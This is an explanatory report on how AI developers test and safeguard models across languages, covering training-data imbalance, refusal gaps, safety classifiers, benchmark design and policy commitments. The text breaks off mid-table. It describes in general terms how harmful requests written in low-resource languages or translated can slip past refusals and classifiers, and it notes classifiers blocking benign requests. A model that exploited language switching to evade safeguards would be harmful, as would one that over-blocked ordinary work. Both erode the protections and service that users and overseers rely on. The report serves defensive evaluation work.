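# Language coverage in AI evaluation, safeguards and access controls for sensitive uses

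## What language coverage means for a restricted AI system

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in a hundred or more languages. Their developers restrict some of what the models can do, especially help with weapons of mass destruction and serious cyber attacks. They do this with safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training the model to refuse, screening requests and answers with separate software, monitoring use, or checking who holds an account.

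Language coverage is the set of languages in which someone has built and checked a given test, safeguard or restriction. The set can differ for each. A developer may have measured a model's general knowledge in forty languages, its refusals in seven, and its ability to help with a biological weapon only in English. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by large AI developers. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes safety training outside English as rare and limited to a handful of languages where it happens at all. Most multilingual safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) cover ten to twenty of the more than 7,000 languages people speak.

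### How a model comes by its languages

A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The model learns its languages together, not one at a time. It learns grammar, facts and the vocabulary of chemistry or programming through the same training, in whatever proportions the text contains them.

Those proportions are very unequal, and are usually measured using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that in July 2026 English accounted for 40.6% of its pages, Turkish for 1.35%, Persian for 0.70% and Arabic for 0.65%. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, puts Tagalog at 0.010% and Khmer at 0.009%, so English has roughly four thousand times as many pages as either.

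Figures in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) show that the number of people who speak a language explains little of this.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of the world's speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% |
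| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Per speaker, English has about thirteen times as many pages as Arabic. German and Japanese do better still than English.

High-resource languages have a lot of digital text available for training and testing models, and low-resource languages have little. The cutoffs are a matter of convention. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, use thresholds from an earlier study. A language counts as high-resource if it accounts for more than 1% of Common Crawl pages, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Turkish would be high-resource based on Common Crawl shares from July 2026, Persian and Arabic would be medium-resource, and Khmer and Tagalog would be low-resource.

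The share of web pages is only a stand-in for the text a developer used for training, which developers seldom publish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix". (A system card is a developer's report of a model's test results and safeguards at release.) For some models, the web share is clearly a poor estimate. Yoo and colleagues point out that Qwen3, which a Chinese laboratory built, has probably seen more Chinese than the web share suggests. *M-GATE* overrides the page counts by hand in several places. For example, it ranks Korean and Arabic above Czech and Indonesian, which have more pages, because the leading laboratories invest in Korean and Arabic. Tagalog has so few pages partly because the Philippine internet runs mostly on English.

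*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on an open model centred on Chinese and English, states that multilingual data made up 4% of the training text and covered about 30 languages. Romance languages accounted for half of that multilingual data and Slavic languages for about 3%, or roughly 0.12% of all the training text. According to the report, the developer kept the multilingual share small because lower-quality data in some languages, especially Arabic and Japanese, could noticeably lower the model's scores in English and Chinese.

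Languages also differ in the kind of text they have available. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched FineWeb-2, a large multilingual collection of web text, and found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 6.8% of the Khmer, but only 0.2% of the Chinese. Mortazavi and colleagues count 72.9 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) in one Persian corpus, which is plenty to learn from, but they find too little labelled material for specialist fields and too little preference data (records of which of two answers a person judged better). Developers use such data to teach a model how to behave. So a language may well have enough text for a model to learn chemistry in it, but too few labelled examples to teach the model when to refuse a chemistry question.

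Cross-lingual transfer, in which a model applies what it learned in one language to another, helps with smaller languages up to a point. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports evidence of this from models trained on mixtures of 1,834 languages. In one experiment, the researchers left English out of the training text. The model still got better at predicting English as they added text from the 25 largest other languages, but got worse as they shifted the balance towards the small ones. Transfer works best between related languages with plenty of text. The experiment measured language skill, so it does not show whether a model's refusals transfer equally well.

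### The finding that started this work

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests at a later stage of training, using examples of good and bad answers that are mostly in English. In 2023 several research groups compared how chat models handled harmful requests in English and in other languages. Refusals learned mainly in English often failed in low-resource languages, even where the models understood the request well enough to answer it. One of these early studies was *All Languages Matter*, by Wang and colleagues (October 2023). Its models and failure rates are long out of date, but later studies followed the same approach. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) review that research in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* and still warn that safety mechanisms may not carry over from English. By February 2026 the issue had also reached diplomacy. The Frontier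 Model Forum notes that the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments recognise a need for evaluations in under-represented languages.

### Ability, safeguards and permission

When a user switches language, this can change what the model can do, whether its safeguards activate, and which version of the model the user is allowed to use, and any of these can change without the others.

Ability is the easiest to measure. Researchers give the model the same test in several languages, and the language gap is the difference between its result in English and its result in another language. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives scores on Global-MMLU, a broad test of knowledge that exists in 42 languages. Yoruba, a Nigerian language, has the widest gap of the 14 languages on the page. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest generally available model, scores 98.5% of its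 English result in Yoruba, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, scores 87.0%. The strongest models therefore lose little general ability in a low-resource language, and a developer cannot rely on poor performance in Yoruba as a safeguard. Models may even be more capable in other languages than in English on some subjects. Some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages, so the Frontier Model Forum warns that testing only in English may understate what a model can provide.

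Safeguards have two basic measures, and improving one can worsen the other. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gave no harmful help. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests it refused. A model that refused everything would have a perfect harmless response rate but be useless. *Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of April 2026, gives a harmless response rate of 97.84% and an over-refusal rate of 0.06%, with minimal differences across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. These results are reassuring for those seven widely spoken languages but provide very little evidence about a language such as Khmer.

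Such figures depend on how the test was written and who marked it. Many multilingual tests are translated from English, which can change the meaning of a question or miss harms that have no English counterpart. A native-authored test is written in the target language. Few organisations can find people to read thousands of answers in dozens of languages, so the marker is often an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers and is itself weaker in some languages than in others.

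Policy determines who may use a restricted AI system. Developers increasingly run trusted access programmes, which give vetted people or organisations a model with fewer restrictions in a sensitive field. A programme may have the same written rules for everyone, but its forms, identity checks and application reviewers may work in only a few languages.

### Which uses count as sensitive

Developers reserve their strictest controls for a few sensitive uses. The Frontier Model Forum lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyber attacks. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns the rare expertise needed to make a new weapon. Anthropic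 treats even Haiku 5.5 as having reached CB-1, so these controls no longer apply only to flagship models.

Another category is general harmful content, such as hate speech, encouragement of disordered eating, or lies about how to vote. Most multilingual safety testing so far has covered this category. Such text does much of the damage itself, and a reviewer who knows the language can usually recognise it. Help with a weapon does damage only if it works, so the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other available resources. Judging uplift takes a specialist in the weapon as well as a reader of the language. If a model stops refusing in some language but gives confused or wrong instructions in it, the safeguard has failed, but the model may give little uplift. Good results on hate speech in Hindi therefore do not show how a model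 will handle a question about a pathogen in Hindi.

Much sensitive knowledge is dual-use. The same laboratory method can be used to develop a vaccine or a weapon. Developers therefore deliberately block some legitimate work, and they change what is blocked from one release to the next. For instance, Anthropic says Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, though other cyber tasks remain blocked.

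### One request through a deployed system

A microbiologist in Ibadan who studies a dangerous pathogen might ask Claude Fable 5.2 for help with a laboratory procedure, writing in Yoruba but using English for the technical terms. Using two or more languages in one message is called code-mixing, and many bilingual people do it routinely without noticing. Her purpose is legitimate, but someone else might send the same message for a harmful purpose.

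Language may matter before she types a question. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one model in two forms: Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is available to everybody, and Mythos, which is for organisations that Anthropic has admitted through its verification programmes. To apply for Mythos, she has to understand the application, and a reviewer has to understand her institution's papers. According to Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language*, users can chat in any language, but the account screens come in only ten, and Yoruba is not one of them.

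Suppose she has ordinary access. Her message then goes through a safety classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those in a restricted area. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) says that every prompt to Fable 5, an earlier version, passes through classifiers that check for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects. A classifier learns from labelled examples. If few of them are in Yoruba, it may let a dangerous request through, or it may react to the English name of the pathogen and block a harmless one. The second error is fairly common in any language. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious and that benign requests would sometimes trigger them. Blocks fell by about 55% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, according to the company's own account in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude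 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). That is an overall figure, so there may be languages in which nothing improved.

When a request to Fable is blocked, an earlier model from Anthropic's Opus line answers instead, Mediasat reports. That model also performs less well in some languages than in English. Even Opus 5.5, the newest in the line, scores only 96.3% as high in Yoruba as in English on Anthropic's table. A mistaken block is therefore probably a little worse for the microbiologist than for a colleague who writes in English.

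If the classifier lets the message pass, the model may still refuse because of its own training, but this layer is imperfect. Anthropic reports that in one test of Haiku 5.5 as a coding agent, without the finished product's extra safeguards, the model refused 84.3% of harmful cyber requests. In Yoruba, refusal also depends on the training transferring from English. The model may also misread the request and refuse something innocent or give a useless answer. To see what a model could do if this layer failed, developers also keep a version with no safeguards, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only".

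A second classifier can then check the answer before the user sees it. Claude usually replies in the language of the question, so this classifier needs its own coverage of Yoruba prose. The problem may be milder for cyber requests than for requests for laboratory procedures, because attack code looks much the same whatever language the user asks in, while procedures have no such common form.

In the last layer, automated monitors and human investigators review stored conversations for patterns that a single message does not reveal, such as one account returning to the same forbidden subject over several weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* in June 2026 that users of Fable 5 had to accept 30 days of data retention. According to *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report from Denar.mk, Fable 5.2 can also run without retention through a system for business customers.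 Stored conversations in Yoruba help only if the monitors work in that language or an investigator reads it. Without stored records, a request that the classifiers missed is harder to discover later, unless another check compensates.

An outside tester who gets a harmful answer can tell that the system failed, but not which part of it. The Frontier Model Forum considers it still unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the classifiers around it, or both. It recommends testing the model on its own and the deployed product separately. The source of the weakness determines whether the developer needs to retrain the model, the classifiers, or both.

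## Choosing which languages to test

No developer could test every language in depth, so each has to choose a few dozen and decide how thoroughly to test each one. Even a benchmark that covers 20 languages leaves out over 99.7% of the world's total. There would be little point in testing many of them, because a model that has seen almost no text in a language is unlikely to explain a laboratory procedure in it.

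### What existing tests leave out

Most safety research is about English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety papers published from 2020 to 2024 at the main conferences and workshops on language processing. Researchers studied English nearly ten times as often as Chinese, and the gap between English and other languages grew over the period. They rarely studied a language other than English on its own. They also often didn't document the language in papers about English, so a reader can easily mistake a result about English prompts for a result about the model in general. The review included only papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, so it probably missed some work on hate speech and toxicity.

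Multilingual benchmarks outside safety also concentrate on high-resource languages. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) found this pattern in 2,024 benchmark studies from 2021 to 2024, selected from 370,000 papers.

Safety datasets that go beyond English tend to cover the same few languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues searched Google Scholar in May 2025, added papers from an earlier survey and an AI search tool, and kept 43 studies after reading the full texts. The datasets in these studies together cover 111 languages. Chinese appears 22 times, French 19 and Italian 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appear once each. Italian appears more often than Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, which each have several times as many speakers, so the ranking probably reflects where researchers work more than who is at risk. Datasets most commonly cover a single language,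 and the next most common size is around eight to ten. Only isolated datasets cover 24, 28, 55 or 107.

The team also sorted the languages into six classes, using an earlier study's scale of how much digital text and labelled data each language has.

| Class of language | Datasets with at least one such language |
|---|---|
| 5: plenty of text and labelled data, with industry and government support | 89.7% |
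| 4: plenty of text, less labelled data, active researchers | 69.2% |
| 3: enough text to benefit from training, too little labelled data | 48.7% |
| 2: a small but growing stock of labelled data | 28.2% |
| 1: very little data and a weak digital presence | 20.5% |
| 0: virtually no digital text | 7.7% |

These shares overstate coverage, because a dataset needs only one language from a class to count. The same applies to the team's figures for language families. About 54% of datasets include a Sino-Tibetan language, but it is usually Chinese. Burmese, from the same family, appears once. The Turkic family, which includes Turkish and Kazakh, and the Dravidian family, which includes Tamil and Telugu, are each represented in fewer than 11% of datasets.

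Adding a low-resource language to a benchmark takes much less work than building a benchmark around it. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) examines 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 of safety and 10 of general ability. Twenty-four include at least one low-resource language. Such languages are the main subject of nine of the ten ability benchmarks but only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks. Researchers evidently know how to collect test material in low-resource languages and have mostly used that skill to measure ability.

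Africa is a clear case of sparse coverage. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) narrowed about 1,500 records to 242 with a keyword filter, then to 50 papers through screening by a Claude model and a manual check. Although they looked for African work in particular, with search terms including Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, they name only three benchmarks in their section on African benchmarks. One of these, LSR, tests refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Mustafa and Wu find Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa largely absent from safety testing.

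A claim that a dataset covers a particular language may have little support. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audits 25 "language slices", the single-language parts of multilingual datasets, in Hausa, Swahili and French. It checks where the text came from, who labelled it, how far the labellers agreed and whether outsiders could obtain it. Claims about a whole dataset routinely did not hold for individual slices. Mustafa and Wu give a similar example in DuoGuard, a safety classifier whose developers claim support for 29 languages. English makes up 81.4% of its seed data, and the developers evaluated it in four high-resource languages.

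Lemofouet and colleagues' review covered only studies written in English and may have missed work published locally. Krasnodębska and colleagues think their search very likely overlooked useful datasets for low-resource languages. The reviews may therefore somewhat overstate the shortfall, especially for countries whose researchers publish in their own language, but it would take a great deal of undiscovered work to change the overall picture.

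### What makes a language worth testing

The Frontier Model Forum recommends choosing languages according to risk, based on the number of speakers, the variety of language families and scripts, low-resource status, threat activity in a region, and the likelihood that attackers will exploit weak safeguards. It also wants developers to allow for dialects and code-mixing. These criteria often conflict. Choosing by number of speakers favours Spanish and Portuguese, where safeguards probably benefit from the languages' closeness to English and large share of web text, while choosing by weak safeguards favours languages that few users write in.

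The number of speakers is a rough guide to how many people a faulty safeguard could affect. It also corrects for the bias of web statistics. Mustafa and Wu point out that Bengali is commonly classed as low-resource by researchers, even though it has about 230 million native speakers. A developer's own records of which languages people write in would be closer to actual exposure. But if a model works badly in Bengali, some Bengali speakers will give up or switch to English, and the records will understate the language's importance.

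**Language family and script.** If models behave similarly in related languages, testing one language from each family gives some information about the others. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study that lends this some support, in which safety training in a carefully chosen subset of languages carried over broadly to others, through groups of languages that a model represents in similar ways. But models can still behave differently in related languages. Mustafa and Wu cite IndoSafety, a benchmark on which models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers at substantially higher rates in Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, which belong to the same family and are spoken in the same country. A developer that tested only formal Indonesian would have overestimated the models' safety in the other three languages.

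Anthropic reported harmful-request results for Claude Mythos Preview in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. They use six scripts, which is good variety for such a short list, but four of the seven are Indo-European and none is Niger-Congo, Austronesian, Dravidian or Turkic. Adding Swahili, Indonesian, Tamil and Turkish would cover those four families, while German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese would only add more Indo-European languages.

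A language can also be written in more than one script. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, and a classifier trained on Devanagari text may not recognise it. The Forum therefore recommends reporting results by script where this matters.

**Threat activity.** A language with few speakers may still deserve attention if people who want to build a weapon or attack a network work in it. The Forum notes that in a country with weak controls on access to biological materials, an answer that would be low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help. A developer might therefore test the languages spoken in such countries more thoroughly. This criterion is the hardest for an outsider to check, because the Forum names no languages or groups and a developer with such information would have good reasons to keep it private. An assessor can at least ask whether specialists in biological or cyber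 threats helped choose the languages.

**Weak safeguards.** This criterion is circular, since a developer has to test a language to learn that its safeguards are weak. A small share of web text is a useful warning sign, but not proof. Mustafa and Wu describe a shared competition in detecting hate speech in Assamese, Bengali, Bodo and English. Bodo had the fewest resources of the four, yet the best system scored 0.85 in Bodo and 0.81 in English on a measure where 1 is perfect. The organisers partly credit a better-made Bodo dataset, on which the labellers agreed more often. The result concerns classifiers, not a model's refusals, and easier test items may explain part of it. Still, a developer that relied on web share alone would have ranked Bodo as the most worrying of the four.

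The list also needs revisiting when a model changes. In experiments by Lemofouet and colleagues, further training on new languages weakened a model's safety behaviour, even when all the added text was harmless. A company that adapts a model for Hausa should therefore repeat its safety tests in Hausa, and probably in the languages it tested before.

**Dialect and code-mixing.** A list that says only "Arabic" doesn't show which variety the tester used. Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic alongside regional dialects that differ in vocabulary and grammar. Most tests ignore such differences. Mustafa and Wu gave 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks a score of zero for dialect and code-mixing, meaning they covered only the standard written form. The exact number is uncertain because one author did the scoring, and when the other rescored a sample of 12 benchmarks, the two agreed on this dimension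 only a little better than chance would predict. They then tightened the definitions and applied them to every benchmark.

Only three of the benchmarks make dialect or code-mixing central to the test. Two of those come from Singapore, where Singlish, the everyday mixture of English, Malay, Hokkien and Tamil, receives official attention and research funding. Mustafa and Wu found no equivalent for South Asia or West Africa, where people mix languages just as much. A test in textbook Yoruba would be only partly relevant to the microbiologist in Ibadan, who writes Yoruba with English technical terms. A careful developer would list this mixture as a separate item.

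### Three tiers of coverage

Testing every language to the same depth is too expensive. Mustafa and Wu report that AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions, and that professional adapters for RTP-LX, a toxicity benchmark in 28 languages, earned between $19 and $54 an hour. Tests of weapons knowledge cost even more, because the Forum wants people who are both fluent in the language and expert in the field.

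The Forum suggests sorting languages into three tiers:

- full coverage for a set of high-priority languages, which the developer chooses by speakers, presence of threat actors, language family, script and available resources;
- basic coverage for additional languages;
- a minimum safety floor for low-resource languages, together with research money for them.

The Forum does not say how many languages belong in each tier, and it does not define the floor. A developer could call almost any programme tiered, so an assessor needs to see which languages and tests each tier includes. One reasonable reading is that the top tier gets native-authored tests of both ability and refusal, with specialists grading the answers, while the second gets a smaller set with some checking by native speakers. The floor might be a fixed set of harmful and benign requests that the developer runs before every release,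 with a minimum score the model must reach.

One criterion for the scheme's top tier is the availability of resources, so languages with the fewest resources end up in the bottom tier, where testing is thinnest, even though their safeguards are most likely to be weak. Cost makes this hard to avoid, but developers can fall into the habit of choosing languages because tests for them already exist. Mustafa and Wu distinguish three kinds of scarcity that help explain why. A language can lack training text, benchmarks, or institutions with the staff and money to build benchmarks. Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali have relatively good safety tests because institutions invested in them, in Bengali's case despite a shortage of text. A developer that finds no benchmark for a language should treat this as a reason to commission one, if the other criteria point to that language.

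### Why deliberate misuse needs a longer list

The Forum makes an exception to its tiers for tests of whether people can deliberately get past safeguards. It says these tests should include more languages, because an attacker can use any language, even one in which the model has few ordinary users.

In ordinary use, people write in the language they normally speak, so the harm in each language is roughly proportional to its number of users. A developer can sensibly put most of its effort into the most widely used languages, and an average score weighted by users is a fair summary of how well the safeguards work. But an attacker can keep trying languages until one works, so the lowest score matters more than the average when testing against attackers.

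Suppose a developer tests 20 languages. The model gives no harmful help in 99% of cases in each of 19 languages, but in only 60% of cases in the twentieth. The simple average is about 97%, but the relevant figure for someone who can write in the twentieth language, or use translation software, is 60%. Yong and colleagues also point out this difference between average and worst-case scores.

As a developer tests more languages, the lowest score can only fall or stay the same. The lowest score from seven languages is therefore an optimistic estimate of the lowest score across all the languages the model understands, including those the developer left out.

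Developers do not need to test all 7,000 languages. They can leave out those in which the model cannot understand a request or give an accurate answer, and those in which an attacker could not read the answer. Older models were too weak in a great many languages to be useful to an attacker. That is now true of far fewer languages, since the strongest models score nearly as well in Yoruba as in English on general knowledge. These scores are only a rough guide to specialist ability, so a developer should be slow to drop a language because of a mediocre score.

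Testing many languages is practical if the first pass is shallow. A developer could run a modest set of requests in every language the model handles competently, then have native speakers and specialists test the languages where the model refuses less often. The first pass will probably rely on translated requests and automatic grading, which are both less reliable in the languages that a longer list adds. A good score at this stage is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a bad one still justifies further testing.

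Existing datasets offer limited help with such work. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that only 30% of the datasets they reviewed were explicitly described as containing adversarial examples, which are requests written to defeat a safeguard. The others may contain some too. Anyone who counts the languages in published safety datasets will therefore overestimate how many languages researchers have used to test safeguards against a determined user.

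### What developers publish

Developers generally say more about the languages a model can use than about the languages in which they have checked its safeguards. Yong and colleagues looked at leading models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. Of 24 models with a published technical report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Those models are now old, and some developers may have done such work without reporting it.

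Anthropic's recent documents have the same imbalance. Its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that output quality varies by language and reports two multilingual benchmarks, Global-MMLU and MILU, both in the chapter on capabilities. The table of contents shows no separate heading for languages in the chapters on biological and chemical risks, cyber attacks or harmful requests.

Public bodies and independent researchers have tested safety in more languages than Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, a 2024 study, tested five models in the 24 official languages of the European Union to see how a language's resources relate to attempts to bypass safeguards through translation. The Forum describes a joint exercise in ten languages, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute with government bodies from Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere. It also mentions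 AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons.

| Test | Subject | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU, which Anthropic uses | General knowledge | 42 |
| MILU, which Anthropic uses | Knowledge, in languages used in India | 11 |
| Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview | Harmful and benign requests | 7 |
| *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* | Getting round safeguards by translation | 24 |
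| Joint exercise led by Singapore | Five categories of harm | 10 |
| AILuminate | Twelve categories of harm | 3, with 5 more planned |

The totals are not directly comparable, since a language may have thousands of questions in one test and a few hundred in another, but they do show that one developer tests safety in far fewer languages than ability. Global-MMLU covers all seven languages in the harmful-request tests and 35 others. In those 35, the benchmark can measure what a Claude model knows, but the Mythos Preview results include no matching refusal figure.

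None of the six tests focuses on biological, chemical or cyber attacks, which is typical of multilingual safety testing. Developers may run private tests in these fields, and there are good reasons not to publish the questions. Publishing a list of the languages tested would reveal much less, although attackers could use it to see which languages the developer had left out. A developer worried about this could give the full list to a government institute or an outside auditor and publish only the number of languages in each tier.

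The number of languages tested is not very informative by itself. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* recommends that developers and dataset makers support their claims for each language separately. The Forum asks for results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm and by testing method, along with how often the graders disagreed. Someone judging a developer's claim to have tested "30 languages" would learn most by asking how many requests were in the least-tested language, who wrote them, and whether a speaker of that language read any of the answers.

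### Commitments and law

The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, are the most direct international statement on the subject so far. According to the Forum, they call for evaluations for under-represented languages, evaluations that suit different cultural contexts, and stronger multilingual capabilities. But they leave developers a lot of discretion over what to test. A company could build a general knowledge test in Hausa and reasonably say that it had acted on the commitments, without checking whether its biology classifier works in Hausa.

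In July 2026, five months after the signing, the Forum cited the commitments in its guidance on multilingual tests for weapons and cyber risks. Unlike the Forum's summary of the commitments, the guidance deals specifically with dangerous capabilities and covers how to choose languages. The Forum is an industry body, and its guidance describes emerging practice without binding anyone.

The European Union's 24 official languages provide a ready-made list. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* used this list and recommended policies that would fit within EU law, to improve models' abilities in these languages and reduce the risk from translated requests. The recommendations created no duty for developers. An official list is useful to a regulator because it is short, nobody can accuse a company of choosing the easy languages, and it includes smaller languages such as Maltese and Irish that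 a developer might otherwise skip. It is a much weaker guide to misuse, because it omits Arabic, Turkish and Russian, which millions of people in the EU speak, and an attacker in Europe can write to a model in any language.

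## Measuring what a model can do in each language

Once a developer has chosen which languages to cover, it needs to know how well the model works in each. This matters for safety as well as usefulness, because failing to refuse a harmful request is more dangerous in a language where the model can give clear instructions.

Most of the figures that developers publish come from multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Many of these tests are based on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an English test that offers four possible answers to each question and covers subjects ranging from school physics to American law. The format suits multilingual work because the model answers with a letter, which a computer can mark the same way in any language.

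### Translated questions and native ones

A tester who wants a knowledge test in Hausa can translate MMLU with software, pay people to translate it, or collect questions originally written in Hausa.

Machine translation is cheap, but it is weakest in the languages that most need new tests. Software might translate "culture", in the laboratory sense, as the word for customs, or drop a "not", causing a model with the necessary knowledge of biology to get the question wrong. Even when the meaning is preserved, the wording often follows English sentence structure in ways no native speaker would write. This can make a question harder because the phrasing is odd, or easier for a model trained mostly on English because the phrasing resembles its training data. Translation can also give away the answer, as when a French question ends in "une" and so rules out every masculine noun among the options.

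Human translators avoid most of these mistakes. OpenAI used professional translators for MMMLU, its version of MMLU in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. Global-MMLU, from the research group Cohere Labs, covers 42 languages by combining machine translation with professional translation and volunteer corrections. Its translation quality therefore probably varies by language.

A perfectly translated benchmark can still test knowledge of the wrong country. *MILU* (Verma, Khan et al., 2024) compares typical MMLU questions with questions from Indian exams. One MMLU question asks which principle the US Supreme Court established in Marbury v. Madison, and another asks about the goal of the Gramm-Rudman Acts, American budget laws of the 1980s. Translated into Telugu, both would still be about American government. The Indian exam questions ask which waves the FASTag toll-payment system uses,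 or how much a government scheme pays small farmers. Much of MMLU is less tied to one country. For example, one question asks about the gravitational acceleration on a Space Shuttle 300 km above the Earth.

Singh and colleagues, who built Global-MMLU, labelled a sample of its questions by whether they require knowledge of a particular culture, so a developer can report scores for the two kinds separately. Anthropic's published scores combine them.

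Scores on translated tests can also be distorted if a model has already seen the original. The English MMLU and its answers have been on the web for years, and models have very likely seen some of it in training. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a February 2026 model, Anthropic warns that many tests draw on material available online, so a model may repeat a remembered answer instead of working one out. If a model remembers the English question and recognises it in Indonesian, its score will overstate its ability in Indonesian. If it fails to recognise the same question in Yoruba, only the English score is inflated, and the gap between English and Yoruba looks too wide. Evaluators cannot tell from the scores alone which of these has happened.

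Questions written originally in each language avoid the translation problems, but they give each language a different test. INCLUDE is the widest benchmark of this type. Anthropic describes it in the Claude Opus 5 system card as covering 44 languages, with questions from regional academic and professional exams. A Greek licensing exam may be harder than a Korean one, so a lower score in Greek does not necessarily mean that the model is worse at Greek.

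OpenAI's IndQA has the same limitation. Indian specialists wrote its questions in Indian languages on subjects such as law, food and literature. The model being tested answers in its own words, and a second model grades the answer against the specialists' criteria. OpenAI kept only questions that its best models at the time mostly failed, which partly explains low scores. It also warned against comparing scores between languages.

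Whether to use translated or local questions depends on the purpose of the test. A developer needs questions from Tamil Nadu to find out whether a model serves people there. Measuring how much ability a model loses when the language changes requires holding the content constant, which only translation does. A carefully checked translation is probably the better choice for chemistry or biology, where the facts are the same everywhere.

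### How exam papers became MILU

Verma and colleagues mixed the two approaches within a single benchmark. To test knowledge in ten Indian languages and English, they took more than 150,000 questions from websites that publish past exam papers. State exams were especially useful because they cover local topics in the state's official language. The team says subject experts at these sites check the answers.

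The team then removed duplicates, text in the wrong language, and questions that depended on images or long passages or had more than four options. They read a large sample at the start and checked another sample from each language at the end. Only about 45% of the questions had a usable subject label, so a model labelled English translations of the rest. The team then merged overlapping labels by hand, which left 41 subjects.

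Some subjects had very few questions in the smaller languages. The team wanted at least 100 per subject in every language, so they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, translate questions from the English set to make up the shortfall. They chose it over dedicated translation software because it can take a question's purpose into account. They also capped each subject at 500 questions per language. The finished test has 79,617 questions, and the team reports that 25% of them are translated.

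That share varies very widely by language. The table shows how much of each language's test is translated, alongside the scores that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

| Language | Questions | Translated from English | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punjabi | 4,099 | 83% | 87.2% | 91.3% |
| Malayalam | 4,321 | 78% | 87.0% | 91.3% |
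| Odia | 4,525 | 69% | 87.9% | 91.8% |
| Gujarati | 4,827 | 57% | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| Kannada | 6,234 | 24% | 91.5% | 94.4% |
| Bengali | 6,638 | 24% | 90.9% | 93.7% |
| Tamil | 6,372 | 24% | 88.8% | 93.0% |
| Marathi | 6,924 | 18% | 89.2% | 92.5% |
| Telugu | 7,304 | 18% | 89.3% | 93.1% |
| Hindi | 14,837 | 1% | 92.8% | 96.3% |
| English | 13,536 | none | 91.7% | 95.0% |

Punjabi, Malayalam and Odia have the most translated questions, and all five models that Anthropic tested score lowest in these languages. Poor translation may be part of the reason. The models may also know these languages less well, because a language with few exam papers online probably has little other text online too. The translated questions also come from subjects that local exams rarely cover, which could make them harder or easier. Anthropic does not give separate scores for translated and original questions, which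 would help to explain the low scores.

All five models also did better in Hindi than in English. The Hindi and English questions come largely from different exam papers, and the Hindi ones may be easier, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that the models know Hindi better.

### Ways to express the gap

The Sonnet 4.6 card was Anthropic's first to assess the difference in performance between English and other languages, and it is still the company's most detailed card on the subject. The table gives its main results on Global-MMLU, which uses the same questions in every language.

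| | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9% | 93.9% | 94.4% | 93.1% |
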